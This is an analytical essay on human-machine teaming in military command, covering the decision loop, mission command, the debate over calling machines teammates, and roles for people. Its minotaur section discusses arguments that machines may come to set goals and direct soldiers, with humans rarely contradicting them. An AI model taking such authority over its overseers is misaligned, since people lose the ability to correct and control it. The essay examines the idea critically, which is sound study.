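# Human-machine teaming in military decision-making: the physical, cognitive and ethical roles of people

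## What human-machine teaming means in a military headquarters

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task and depend on each other's work to complete it. The machine may be a drone, a robotic vehicle, or software on a staff officer's screen. Much of the change happens in headquarters, though writing about the subject tends to focus on weapons. There, a commander and a staff of officers collect reports, work out what the enemy is doing, draft plans and issue orders. Software already does some of this work, and planners expect it to do much more. How much of the rest should stay with people, and why, is an open question.

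People in the field use its terms loosely, but a single decision can introduce most of them. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under trees at the edge of a village, forty kilometres behind the front. It may be a missile launcher, and launchers move, so the headquarters staff have perhaps fifteen minutes to decide whether to strike it.

### One strike, step by step

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist, described decisions in combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually shortened to the OODA loop. He argued that the side that gets through the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. The cycle is also useful for identifying where software can enter the decision process.

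Observing comes first, and sensors produce far more data than anyone can watch. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from two defence think tanks, RUSI in Britain and the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States, describes machine learning that filters out the false alarms that would otherwise overwhelm acoustic detectors of drones and helicopters. In the launcher case, image-recognition software has gone through hours of footage and drawn a box around one vehicle. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, does this kind of work, using algorithms to detect, categorise and flag objects in surveillance video.

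Orienting is working out what the observation means, such as whether the vehicle is a launcher, a timber lorry or a decoy, and who lives in the houses next to it. Software can compare the image with radar tracks, radio intercepts and last week's photographs, and attach a confidence score. An opponent will aim his deception at this step. Kaushal and colleagues point out that a few stickers that would not fool a driver can make an image classifier misread a road sign, and that armies may hide missiles in ordinary shipping containers. A high score for "launcher" therefore means that the picture resembles the launchers in the training data, and the staff must find out whether somebody built the object to look that way.

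Someone then decides whether to strike, wait, send a second drone in closer, or leave the vehicle alone. Software can list and rank the options, with the weapons in range, the minutes to impact and an estimate of damage to the houses. The ranking depends on what someone judged important when choosing which factors the program counts and how heavily.

Finally, acting includes assigning fire missions and guiding munitions as well as firing them. A Ukrainian program called GIS Arta distributes requests for artillery fire among many guns and types of ammunition, and Kaushal and colleagues say it does this much faster than traditional procedures. The missile or shell may steer itself over the last stretch. Afterwards the drone checks whether the target was destroyed, and the cycle starts again.

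### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Some of this software is automation and some comes closer to autonomy. Automation carries out a narrow task by rules that a designer fixed beforehand. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use "autonomy" to mean some authority to choose actions and some ability to cope with situations that nobody programmed in. They illustrate the difference with a pilot who casually trusts the autopilot with his life but would recoil if his commander replaced his trusted wingman with an autonomous drone on a dangerous mission. His safety depends on both machines, but with the drone he also has to wonder what it will do in a situation nobody has rehearsed.

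The line between automation and autonomy is not sharp. Lyons and colleagues concede that all machines are ultimately algorithms, so the distinction depends partly on how the user sees the machine. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, treat autonomy as simply a higher level of automation. For military purposes, it is more useful to ask whether a system can carry out a particular function without continuous human control, and for how long. A drone may be able to navigate by itself for an hour but be unable to select a target.

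Decision-support systems are also distinct from weapons. They sort information, propose targets or draft plans for a person who decides. The software that draws the box around the vehicle or ranks the options is decision support, while the missile that homes in on the vehicle is a weapon with some autonomy. Public argument about "killer robots" is mostly about weapons. Nearly everything new inside a headquarters is decision support, and a person always decides, at least formally, before its output leads to harm.

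Soldiers and lawyers describe that person's position in relation to the decision cycle. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot fire until they approve the particular strike. They are *on the loop* if the system will fire by itself while they watch and can stop it. They are *out of the loop* if they have no part once they have switched the system on. If the duty officer does nothing, because she is busy or the radio link has dropped, the system will spare the suspected launcher if she is in the loop but strike it if she is on the loop.

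These labels, too, fit functions better than whole systems. If a drone flies and searches unsupervised but needs a person's approval to release a weapon, people are out of the loop for navigation and in the loop for firing. The AI handbook of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), one of the expert centres that serve NATO, stresses the importance of having a person in or on the loop when armed forces use AI in high-stakes settings. A person in either position may still lack the time or information to make a considered decision, which is why diplomats and lawyers have proposed further standards for human control.

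### Command, control and intent

Command and control are distinct, though military writers habitually run the two words together. Command is the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the result. Control is directing and adjusting forces to carry out the decision. In the launcher case, command covers judging whether the strike is worth its risks, and answering to an inquiry if the vehicle turns out to have been a lorry full of refugees. Control covers moving the drone, choosing the gun battery and clearing friendly aircraft out of the shell's path. A headquarters could hand most of the control to software while command formally stayed with the same people.

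Western armies prefer mission command, in which the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. The "why" is called the commander's intent. Suppose an order reads "keep enemy missiles off the river crossing until our last vehicles are over on Thursday night". A battery commander who loses radio contact can still act sensibly. She can see that jamming an enemy launcher, or blocking its only road out of a village, would serve the purpose as well as destroying it, and that by Friday there may be no reason to attack it. She could not work this out from an order that said only "destroy launchers".

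Machines could make command more or less centralised. Kaushal and colleagues expect that automating staff work would let small units plan, arrange supplies and coordinate with neighbouring units without a large staff, giving fairly junior officers more authority. They also report that China's People's Liberation Army has mostly emphasised the opposite use, with decision aids that let senior commanders direct tactical formations themselves. They don't say which approach will do better, but they warn against assuming that local control is safe. In financial markets, for example, algorithmic trading gave individual traders more control over their own trades but made the market as a whole harder to predict.

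### Teaming and collaboration

Kaushal and colleagues distinguish two terms that other writers use interchangeably. Human-machine *collaboration* focuses on cognitive tasks, especially decision-making. Human-machine *teaming* focuses on a wider range of complex tasks in physical space, and they define it by two-way feedback, in which person and machine each change how the other behaves. They contrast an artillery piece with a drone that classifies targets on its own. The artillery piece is a tool because its crew know what it can do and can predict the result, barring accidents, and it produces no information that they have to take into account. With the drone, the operator's instructions limit where it flies and what it may do, and its reports change what the operator does next.

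Teaming and collaboration both exclude full autonomy, in which people only design and start a system. On this account, the defining feature of both is that people and machines depend on each other. Kaushal and colleagues explain this dependence by comparative advantage. People are better at creative exploration and tasks that depend on context, while machines are better at tasks that require volume, precision, speed and repetition. They advise delegating as much as possible to machines and moving people to the limit of what machines can do. That limit shifts whenever machines improve, so the advice doesn't fix a permanent human share of the work. They also say that teaming can be a step towards greater autonomy.

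Most work in a headquarters is collaboration by the guide's definitions, but few others use the term that way. Chen and colleagues rank the terms by closeness, from interaction through collaboration to teaming, so "collaboration" means a looser relationship than teaming rather than a different kind of work. NATO's centres use "teaming" for staff work and planning. Readers of military documents therefore have to check what the writer means by either word.

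The confusion is partly historical. The idea entered planning with the "third offset strategy", which the Pentagon pursued in the mid-2010s under Bob Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense. An offset is an attempt to cancel an opponent's advantage, typically in numbers, with a different kind of strength. Precision weapons had served this purpose against the Soviet Union, and Work looked to AI and autonomous systems working alongside people. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a concept note on human-machine teaming in 2018. By 2024 Kaushal and colleagues no longer assumed that the West would hold a technological lead over China, and argued that any advantage would have to come from how well forces combined people with machines that both sides could build. NATO's recent work applies the idea to the headquarters that run whole campaigns. *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in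 Command and Control at operational level* (Saylam, Bakx and colleagues, 2025) proposes teaming as a foundation for command across land, sea, air and the other domains. A follow-up paper, NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), names culture, knowledge of the systems, trust and training as the conditions for "true teaming".

### The quarrel over the word "team"

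The phrase "true teaming" implies that some of what is called teaming may not be teaming. Several groups of researchers think "teaming" is the wrong word, for different reasons.

*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, argues that "teaming" is now used so loosely that it excludes nothing. A drone whose software recognises targets and passes them to an artillery unit fits the wording of the British concept note, but the study regards this as people using an advanced tool. Its own test for a team requires shared mental models (a common picture of the task and of each other's roles), two-way communication, shared awareness of the situation, tasks that pass back and forth as needed, and real self-direction in the machine. The study places existing systems on a scale from tool through collaborator to teammate. A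 remotely piloted surveillance drone is at the tool end, Project Maven is a little further along, and the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one, is further still. It places no system that existed in February 2024 at the teammate end. Where that assessment depends on what software can do, it will date quickly.

Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, raise an objection that should last longer, because better software does not obviously answer it. A person who relies on a teammate is vulnerable, and in a human team the teammate is vulnerable too. A machine has no stake in its own survival and nothing to gain or lose. Engineers tend to translate "vulnerability" into "risk", which they can express as a probability, and Greenberg and Marble argue that this leaves out what gives trust between people its meaning. In the launcher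 case, if the strike kills a family, the intelligence officer who vouched for the target faces an inquiry and has to live with the result, while the classifier is only updated.

Others object to the word "teammate" because they think it plays down human responsibility and encourages designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently. McCarthy (2024) reviews this school of thought, led by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*. One member of the school observes that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer.

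McCarthy reports the reply that these critics confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A machine can be a teammate of humans without resembling them, as long as it cooperates with them on problems where each depends on the other. A human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed similarly said that human teams are the wrong standard for something so unlike a human. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, a study of human-robot teamwork, offers a usable definition of interdependence, which separates required dependencies, without which the joint activity fails, from opportunistic ones, which only improve it. The headquarters and the classifier have required dependencies on each other, because the staff cannot search all the footage without the classifier, and the classifier cannot establish who lives in the village.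 If the software points a second camera at the road out of the village without being asked, the staff benefit from an opportunistic dependency.

Thinking in these terms also shows how such arrangements can fail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. According to *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, the car's sensors had registered her six seconds before impact, but engineers had disconnected its automatic braking to improve the ride, and the system did not warn the operator, who braked a second too late. On that account, the missing warning explains the failure, whether the car is called a tool or a teammate.

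People seem to treat machines as teammates in some ways but not others. Greenberg and Marble describe an experiment in which participants worked with a human or an autonomous partner and were told to treat it either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Those told to treat it as a teammate sent more messages about the task, and as many to the machine as to the human. But participants acknowledged messages and commented on performance only when the partner was human. A 2026 review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, likewise finds that people tend to see AI as a subordinate and not as a true teammate.

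Interdependence is enough to justify "team" as a description of how people and machines work together, and the term usefully directs attention to who must tell whom what, and when. But interdependence is not evidence that the machine shares the blame. A staff officer both depends on colleagues and shares the blame with them, so calling a machine a teammate can lead people to assume that it shares the blame too.

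Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, tries to avoid that slide by arguing that people should think of themselves as handlers of opaque AI systems, as they are of military dogs. A dog can be trained and is often reliable, but it sometimes does what nobody wanted, and its handler is clearly responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood prefers this comparison to the popular image of the centaur, half human and half horse, because a centaur is a single creature, which hides the fact that the machine can keep running without the human. He also separates trust in performance (whether a system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). For example, software might find launchers very reliably but never register the houses beside them.

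The comparison works well for responsibility but less well for trust. Wood bases a handler's trust on familiarity, which helps the handler sense when an animal is about to misbehave. Greenberg and Marble note that dogs are highly sensitive to their handlers' moods. A dog's character does not change overnight, but targeting software can behave differently after an update, and an officer who has spent a year learning how the old version behaves may know little about the new one.

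## The claim that people's work moves from physical to cognitive to ethical

Military planners often say that machines shift soldiers' work from physical to cognitive to ethical tasks. Engines took over physical work, and people went on to watch, calculate and plan. Software is now taking over much of that too, which on this account will leave people with moral judgement and responsibility for the result. The account is partly true, but it combines several claims that rest on quite different evidence, and in some kinds of fighting one of the shifts seems to happen in reverse.

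### Three kinds of contribution

A person contributes physically through effort and presence. Effort means lifting shells, digging, or climbing through a window with a load. Presence means being somewhere and being vulnerable there. Troops stationed in an allied country, for example, deter an attack partly because the attacker would have to kill them. Presence is easy to overlook because a robot that can do the lifting seems to replace the person completely. The UK Ministry of Defence's concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) describes how the Chinese navy pulled an American underwater drone out of the sea and handed it back five days later. The Ministry suggests that China would have treated a crewed warship differently. It also doubts that allies or opponents will ever see uncrewed systems as a commitment comparable to "boots on the ground".

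The cognitive contribution is perceiving and reasoning. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance*, a systematic review, reproduces an international expert panel's list of the mental functions that matter most in military tasks, in order of importance. Attention and vigilance come first, then processing speed, then the control that lets a person choose one response and suppress another. The list also includes understanding what other people are thinking. The review's example of a task that needs processing speed is engaging a target with a weapon, so cognitive work in this sense includes much of what riflemen do.

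People's ethical contribution is to make moral judgements and accept responsibility, but a person can do one without the other. An officer may be accountable for a strike in which software made every assessment, and an analyst may correctly judge that a strike is wrong but lack the authority to stop it.

A single act can also require all three contributions. The Ministry of Defence imagines a soldier assaulting a building who meets a figure with a gun and has to decide whether it is a combatant or a child who has picked the gun up. The soldier has to climb into the room, recognise a child in bad light, and hold fire at some risk to himself. Having a robot do the climbing would also change the cognitive and ethical contributions, because whoever decides would see the room through the robot's camera and would no longer be the one at risk.

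### Where the claim comes from

*Beyond DOTMLPF-P* (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) predicts the first step, from physical to cognitive work. Five officers studying at the US Army War College wrote it to answer a question from General James Rainey, who commanded the organisation that plans the Army's future. (DOTMLPF-P is the Pentagon's checklist for designing a force: doctrine, organisation, training and so on.) They call it "almost certain" (86 to 99 per cent on their scale) that military personnel will need much less physical and more technical skill by 2040. At one point in the key findings, though, they call the same shift from physical to cognitive roles only "likely" (56 to 70 per cent).

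Frazier and colleagues' main illustration is a figure reproduced from *The implications of emerging technology on military human performance research priorities*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Science and Medicine in Sport*. The figure shows the demands on a soldier moving from physical to cognitive at each level of war. The paper is about research priorities, and an expected change in demand is a good reason for scientists to study cognition more, but it is a much weaker reason for 86 per cent certainty. The other studies they cite concern simulation, AI planning aids and drone swarms. These make it plausible that soldiers will operate more software, but have little bearing on whether soldiers will carry less.

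People who train soldiers have started to act on the same expectation. Defense One (2026) reported that the US Army was reconsidering its health and fitness training at Fort Benning, though a spokesperson there did not yet know how the changes would work. One specialist told the outlet that wearable sensors and consumer AI could show how people perform on technological tasks as well as physical ones.

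The argument that people's work moves from cognitive to ethical has to be pieced together from several documents. Frazier and colleagues cover part of it in chapters on which functions will stay with people. They think it highly likely that commanders alone will still make strategic decisions in a crisis in 2040, because AI will not reproduce human rationality and intention well enough. They think it almost certain that looking after soldiers' morale and welfare will remain a human task. With less confidence, they add three tasks that arise from working with machines: understanding what the machine can and cannot do, monitoring its performance, and resolving conflicts when it does something the people working with it did not expect. Another chapter forecasts that by 2035 armies will select people for "moral acuity", along with adaptability, cultural intelligence and digital competence.

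Other parts of the claim come from other sources. The Ministry of Defence states that risk "will remain a human responsibility". In *Implications of future technology environments*, a study for Australia's defence science organisation, Wise and Skues (2024) set out to identify the mental and physical skills that future soldiers will need. They hold that the shifting boundary between people and machines makes it necessary to re-examine responsibility and trust. Together, these statements produce the full sequence from physical to cognitive to ethical work.

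Frazier and colleagues confidently forecast that people's work will move from physical to cognitive, but they also expect machines to take a growing share of ethical work. They scored people and machines on six criteria drawn from three approaches to ethics, which judge an act by rules, by care for others, or by its consequences. For 2024 they rated people well ahead on flexibility and on noticing and responding to emotion. By 2040 they expect machines to be more flexible, better at maximising good consequences and slightly more attentive to emotion, and they expect people and machines to make more ethical decisions together. The scores are the pooled opinions of five officers, gathered in a structured exercise after some months of reading.

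*Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), written by a team from the previous year's class in answer to another of General Rainey's questions, also complicates the cognitive stage of the sequence. It places military systems on four scales: how conversational they are, how autonomous, how broad in capability, and how far they have a robotic body. The team expects command and control in 2040 to have moved mostly to people on the loop. They think many staff officers, whose work is almost entirely cognitive, will no longer sit with the commander, because artificial agents working from scattered locations will have replaced or supplemented them. They therefore expect machines to move into cognitive work by 2040, whereas the other team expects soldiers to do so, and both could easily be right. Adams and colleagues claim only moderate confidence and say that they were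 not experts in the subject.

### What the British concept note expects machines to take first

The Ministry of Defence wrote its concept note to guide planning up to 2035. It is the most useful of these documents because it offers a reason why machines take over some tasks before others.

It is better known for its three phases. In the *augment* phase, machines add modestly to what a force already does. Most are remotely operated, and decision aids handle single narrow jobs such as recognising faces. In the *parallel* phase, machines work alongside older equipment as its equals, cover more ground and collect so much information that the force has to automate sorting it. In the *supersede* phase, cheap and mature machines make some existing equipment obsolete. They can do this directly, as when an uncrewed fighter reacts faster than any pilot, or indirectly, as when swarms destroy so many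 fuel tankers that heavy tanks cannot move. The Ministry's model is naval aviation. Aircraft scouted for battleships in 1914, later fought beside them, and by 1941 carriers dominated war at sea. The phases overlap, and the Ministry declines to date them.

These three phases describe what happens to equipment, so they don't correspond to physical, cognitive and ethical work. An aircraft carrier that supersedes a battleship still needs thousands of sailors, and the change of ship does not determine whether those sailors lift, think or judge.

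The concept note's rule of thumb is that how easily a task can be automated depends on how readily someone could codify it, which means how clear its rules, its measures of success and the features a machine must recognise are. By that test, accounting, insurance estimates and medical diagnosis are fairly easy to automate, while waiting on tables and caring for the elderly are difficult, although these two jobs usually pay much worse. Planners tend to assume that a task is hard to automate if people find it mentally hard, which the Ministry considers a poor assumption.

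The word "codify" can mislead, because it suggests that a programmer has to write the rules down. Nobody can write down rules for recognising a face. The Ministry lists images among the material that algorithms handle less well, but concedes in the same passage that machines increasingly outperform people at image recognition. It also mentions DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at the highest level in four hours by playing against itself. Both tasks have a clear score. Someone can check whether the label was right or who won the game, and the machine can train until it scores well. On this reading, machines will first take the tasks where success can be measured easily and often.

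Codifiability cuts across the three contributions. Each has tasks near both ends of the range:

| Contribution | Easier to codify | Harder to codify |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Flying a drone through open air | Clearing a cluttered building |
| Cognitive | Sorting reports, calculating firing data | Predicting what a frightened person will do |
| Ethical | Checking a target against a list of protected sites | Deciding whether a target is worth the danger to people nearby |

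If the rule is right, machines should move down the middle column in all three rows at once, rather than finishing the physical row before starting on the cognitive one.

Armies can use the rule to identify what they can automate, but not to decide what they should. The Ministry warns against automating everything possible and leaving people to do the rest, which it expects to produce forces that are cheap but less resilient and less effective. This warning is hard to reconcile with the advice of Kaushal and colleagues to delegate as much as possible to machines. The disagreement matters for the three-step claim because nobody has designed a role made up of the remaining tasks so that a person can do it well.

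The Ministry also limits its conclusions to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and accepts that they will no longer be valid when or if machines approach the general ability of a human brain. The general-purpose language models that Frazier and colleagues used to help research their report already fit the narrow description poorly. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, from the US Air Force's centre for professional education, poses a research question that treats the widespread integration of artificial *general* intelligence as a "strategic certainty". If that is correct, the Army can't rely on the 2018 forecast that people will go on understanding context better than machines for a long time. The test of codifiability might still apply, but far more tasks would pass it.

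### A description, a forecast or a rule

The three-step claim may mean any of three things. As a description of the past, it means soldiers used to do mostly physical work and now do more mental work. As a forecast, it means this shift will continue until mainly ethical work is left. As a rule, it means people ought to keep the ethical part whatever machines become able to do.

The claim is roughly right that people's work has become less physical, but new machines also create physical work. The Ministry's first example of military adaptation is the move from sail to steam, which ended much of the hauling on ropes but required men to shovel coal below deck.

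The work people do in a unit can also become more cognitive on average without anyone moving from physical to cognitive work. Suppose a unit of sixty has forty-eight people who load, carry and dig, and twelve who observe, calculate and command. If machines replace the forty-eight, the proportion of people doing cognitive work rises from a fifth to the whole, but the remaining twelve do the same jobs as before. Retraining a loader as a drone operator is a different change and calls for different plans. An army that expects to retrain people will spend money on courses, while one that expects to replace them will recruit fewer.

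Testing the forecast requires a measure, and the obvious measures could give different results. By 2040, an army might have a smaller share of its personnel in the infantry but still need those soldiers to be as physically strong as ever. The forecast would then be correct by the infantry's share of personnel but not by fitness standards.

Evidence about what machines can do could refute a prediction that people's work will become ethical, but not a rule that it should. Military writing blurs the two by using the word "will". When the Ministry of Defence writes that risk "will remain a human responsibility", it could be predicting that machines will stay bad at weighing risk in context, or it could be requiring people to answer for risk however good machines become. The difference matters if machines improve. The Ministry raises the possibility that some highly automated weapons will comply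 better with the legal duties to tell combatants from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, and says that a state might then find it difficult to justify not using them. Anyone who wanted people in charge only because machines were worse at this would then have to give way, while anyone who thinks people should answer for killing could keep that view but would need an argument that doesn't depend on the machines' failings.

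### One artillery battery, attacked three ways

Take an enemy battery of six howitzers in an orchard, two hundred metres from a farmhouse.

In the oldest version, a forward observer lies on a ridge with binoculars, a map and a radio. He sees the flashes, works out where the enemy guns are and sends the position back. A small team at his own gun line turns it into a direction, an elevation and a charge, and the crews lift shells that weigh more than forty kilograms each. He watches where the first shells land and sends corrections until they fall among the enemy howitzers. Most of these people do heavy physical work, and all of them are in danger, since the enemy can trace shells back to the guns that fired them. A few do calculations, and the observer also has an ethical role. He can see the farmhouse, and if a family runs into the yard he can call for the guns to stop. The commander who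 allowed fire so close to the house is accountable for that decision.

A remotely piloted aircraft can replace the observer and the guns. Its pilot and sensor operator sit in a ground station that may be on another continent, where the enemy guns cannot reach them. They watch the orchard for hours, get approval and fire guided missiles. Perceiving and interpreting take up far more of the total effort, because people or machines have to go through the data the aircraft collects. By the Ministry of Defence's count, one flight of an MQ-9 Reaper already produced twenty to forty laptops' worth of data in 2018. Physical work continues at the airfield, where ground crews fuel, arm and repair the aircraft.

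This change best fits the first step of the claim, but the crew's distance does not make the task purely mental. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, a review, describes research suggesting that drone pilots suffer high levels of psychological stress although nobody is shooting at them. One possible reason is that a pilot who has watched a man's daily routine knows him in a way that a gunner almost never does. Another is that many crews drive home from the war every day, with little time to adjust. If familiarity with the target explains the stress, removing crews from physical danger has made the moral side of their work harder to ignore.

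In the third version, software nominates the target. It matches the tracks of incoming shells with radio intercepts and drone video, marks the orchard, ranks it above a dozen other targets and proposes a friendly battery within range. An officer at headquarters sees the nomination with a confidence score and approves it. A program like Ukraine's GIS Arta passes the mission to the guns, where crews lift the same forty-kilogram shells as in the first version.

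Between the first version and the second, physical work fell and cognitive work grew. Between the first and the third, people lost most of the finding, calculating and choosing but still did as much lifting. The direction of change therefore depends on which part of the job the army automates, and it does not have to start with the guns. The observer on the ridge was already making an ethical contribution while people still did the physical and cognitive work. In the third version, that contribution falls mostly to the approving officer, who has less information than the observer had. If the data do not show the family in the yard, she may never learn that they are there.

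Robots may eventually take over work on the gun line too. Adams and colleagues cite a RAND proposal for a robotic vehicle with a 120-millimetre gun and an automatic loader that holds sixty rounds and fires fifteen a minute. Machines would then take over the physical work after the cognitive work. However, the vehicle would run out of ammunition after four minutes of firing at that rate, and someone would have to resupply it.

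### Whether physical work really goes first

In 2018 the Ministry of Defence expected the last roles to be automated to be those that need versatility in cluttered places and constant attention to context, such as infantry assault in a town. Opening doors, handling ropes and ladders and shifting rubble are close to instinctive for people, but the Ministry called them "exceptionally difficult or impossible" for a robot. That judgement depends on the state of robotics, so it may not last. It is still odd to find it in the literature behind the three-step claim, because it puts one of the most physical jobs in any army among the last to be automated.

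Research on today's soldiers also gives little sign that the body has become less important. *Alternating Attention and Physical Fitness*, a study of how attention and fitness relate to soldiers' level of combat training, found that strength and endurance had the greatest influence and recommended emphasising them. But these results concern current combat training, and an army training for past wars would produce them too, so they don't refute a forecast for 2040.

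Physical and mental performance are also hard to separate within one person. Skinner (2019) argues in *The Integrated Digital Soldier Concept*, a paper on an Australian Army website, that overburdened soldiers think less well, take in less information and so lose track of the situation, and that this decline comes faster as the load gets heavier. Headsets, radios and batteries all add to the load. Equipment that gives soldiers more cognitive work could therefore also make them worse at it. On Skinner's account, soldiers whose main job is thinking still need to be fit to do it well.

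The war in Ukraine offers evidence both for and against the claim. Sparrow and Henschke, two philosophers who write on military technology, noted reports in 2023 that the Ukrainian military had gone some way towards letting computers allocate targets. Adams and colleagues cite a press report from the same year that Ukrainian developers were building drones that could find and attack targets without human supervision. Both are examples of machines taking over cognitive tasks. In the same years, infantry on both sides still dug trenches, carried ammunition and wounded men, and fought for ruined villages on foot. Drones made this work more dangerous, but it was still necessary. One war can't settle what soldiers will do in 2040, but this one shows that a force can automate much of its observation and decision-making while its soldiers' work remains overwhelmingly physical.

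The difference between domains probably explains much of the disagreement. Uncrewed systems had their early successes in the air, where there are few obstacles and no objects to pick up. The foreword to Air University's *Human Machine War* opens with a list of things that are not changing, and the second is that people live on land. The decline of people's physical role in war is much easier to see in an air force's history than in an army's.

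### Centaurs and minotaurs

Most planners who accept the three-step claim picture the resulting team with a person at its head. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, named this arrangement "centaur warfighting", because a centaur has a human head. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) summarises his argument that machines are better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better in unexpected circumstances and at moral dilemmas, so in most situations the two together will beat either alone. The Ministry of Defence uses chess to make a similar case. Scharre's model for this kind of team is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar bombs. It could do so unsupervised, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

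Sparrow and Henschke think that many future teams will instead be minotaur teams, in which the machine sets the goals and chooses the targets, and people carry out its decisions. The name comes from the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

They begin by observing that early AI researchers expected chess and mathematics to be difficult for machines, and walking, seeing and handling objects to be easy, but nearly the reverse proved true. AI was also advancing much faster than robotics when they wrote. They infer that for the foreseeable future it will often be easier to replace the people who direct than the people who lift, load and climb. On land, people have to move ordnance, build defences and clear buildings. At sea, people have to load and maintain weapons and service engines, while choosing a ship's route or ranking its targets is within reach of software.

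Sparrow and Henschke partly accept the objection that robotics will catch up, and even recommend heavy investment in robots to anyone who wants to avoid minotaurs, teams in which machines direct people. But they point out that software able to cope with mud, rubble and surprise would also be better at directing a battle. Better robots would therefore relieve people of physical work without putting them back in charge.

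Sparrow and Henschke also cite civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm decides where to store each item, and a handheld device sends a worker to fetch it. The workers could not find the goods by themselves, because the arrangement follows no order that a person could learn. Software also assigns many long-haul lorry drivers their loads and routes, monitors their driving and sometimes penalises them automatically. These examples show that minotaur teams exist and can be efficient. They're less convincing as a guide to combat, because warehouse algorithms don't face an enemy trying to mislead them. The Ministry of Defence stresses how easily an opponent can poison the data that an AI system relies on. However, opponents deceive human commanders too. The civilian cases transfer best to military stores and transport, where Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs at the very least.

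Scharre objects that machines cannot make the contextual and moral judgements that targeting requires. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the context often makes the judgement easy. In a particular stretch of ocean every enemy submarine may be a lawful target, and existing software can tell a submarine from a fishing boat. The Ministry agrees that machines will probably dominate simple areas that contain only combatants. This answer is fair as far as it goes, but somebody has to decide that an area is this simple and notice when it no longer is, for example because a column of refugees has entered it. The difficult judgement is then about the area rather than the single target, and it may be no easier for software to make.

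Sparrow and Henschke's most important premise is that a machine's advice will acquire the force of an order once the machine performs so well that overruling it endangers the soldier and everyone near him. The US Army, for example, has been developing a mixed-reality headset for infantry and has asked industry for software to detect targets, plan missions and act as a "digital battlefield assistant". People tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right, and a soldier may have good reason to defer to this software, since it draws on sensors that he cannot see. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some existing systems, including Scharre's own example, are already minotaurs, with the machine in charge, because a person who never contradicts the machine is not really leading it.

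How often people contradict machines varies between experiments. Even if they rarely do, the argument has a gap, because people can let a machine decide how to reach a goal and still choose the goal themselves. A driver who obeys a navigation app at every junction has still chosen where to go, unlike a lorry driver whose firm's software picks the destination. Whether an infantry squad is a minotaur therefore depends on who chose its objective, as well as on how faithfully it follows the headset.

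Sparrow and Henschke also give competitive and ethical reasons for adopting minotaurs. A faster force leaves its opponent less time to think, which pushes both sides to hand decisions to machines. Commanders also have a duty to avoid killing their own troops by mistake and to spare them unnecessary risk, and a society fighting in a just cause has reason to want to win. If minotaurs do all of this better, Sparrow and Henschke conclude, armies will have strong moral reasons to adopt them. They are uneasy about that conclusion, mainly because it lets machines send people to their deaths, and they do not claim to have resolved the conflict. The prediction that minotaurs will beat centaurs is the least tested part of their case. They admit that an AI general is not yet feasible, because simulations do not represent weapons, terrain and populations accurately enough for a machine to learn from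 them. This is the Ministry's test of codifiability applied to generalship. A machine has no reliable measure of success in war to train against, and until simulations provide one, its advantage will be greatest in narrower tasks such as ranking targets.

They also concede that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary, which changes what their argument proves. A squad that follows an AI squad leader is a minotaur, but if the unit also includes the human officer who commands the AI, it looks like a centaur. Even if a machine directed all of a nation's forces, elected politicians would presumably set the war aims.

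The three-step claim is therefore more likely to be true of senior people than of junior ones. A colonel whose staff work is now done by software may be left to decide what the operation is for and how much danger to accept, and to answer for those decisions. A private soldier in the same operation may lose the cognitive part of his work and keep the physical part, which reverses the sequence. It is less clear what happens to his moral judgement, because he still has to decide whether to shoot when he meets someone armed, no matter who or what sent him there.

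## Observing, controlling and employing autonomous systems

People who work with an autonomous system can have three roles. *Observing* means watching the system at work, *controlling* means directing its actions, and *employing* means deciding whether, where and for what purpose to use it. An infantryman who follows instructions from a headset and the officer who sent him into the building may depend on the same software in different roles. A person's role determines what they need to know, what they can change, and what others can fairly hold them responsible for.

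| Role | Needs to know | Can change | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | What the system is doing, and what normal behaviour looks like | Nothing directly, but can warn whoever has control | Noticing trouble and reporting it |
| Controlling | The system's present state and task, and what each instruction will do | Its route, its sensors, its target, how much it does by itself | The instructions they gave or failed to give |
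| Employing | The purpose, the area, who else is in it, and where the system tends to fail | Whether it goes at all, where, for how long and with what permissions | The choice to use it, and results that a careful person would have foreseen |

Observing, controlling and employing are only one way to sort roles, and armed forces divide them differently. Lutz (2016), in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and the Joint Force*, summarises the US Joint Concept for such systems. Its central idea is that by 2035 American forces will employ integrated teams of people and machines in many combinations. Here, "employ" refers to using the whole team, including the operators. In *Generating Human-Machine Teams*, the British Army expects soldiers first to control machines, then to task them, and finally just to supervise them, with less burden on the user at each stage. Supervising is close to observing,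 while tasking falls between controlling and employing.

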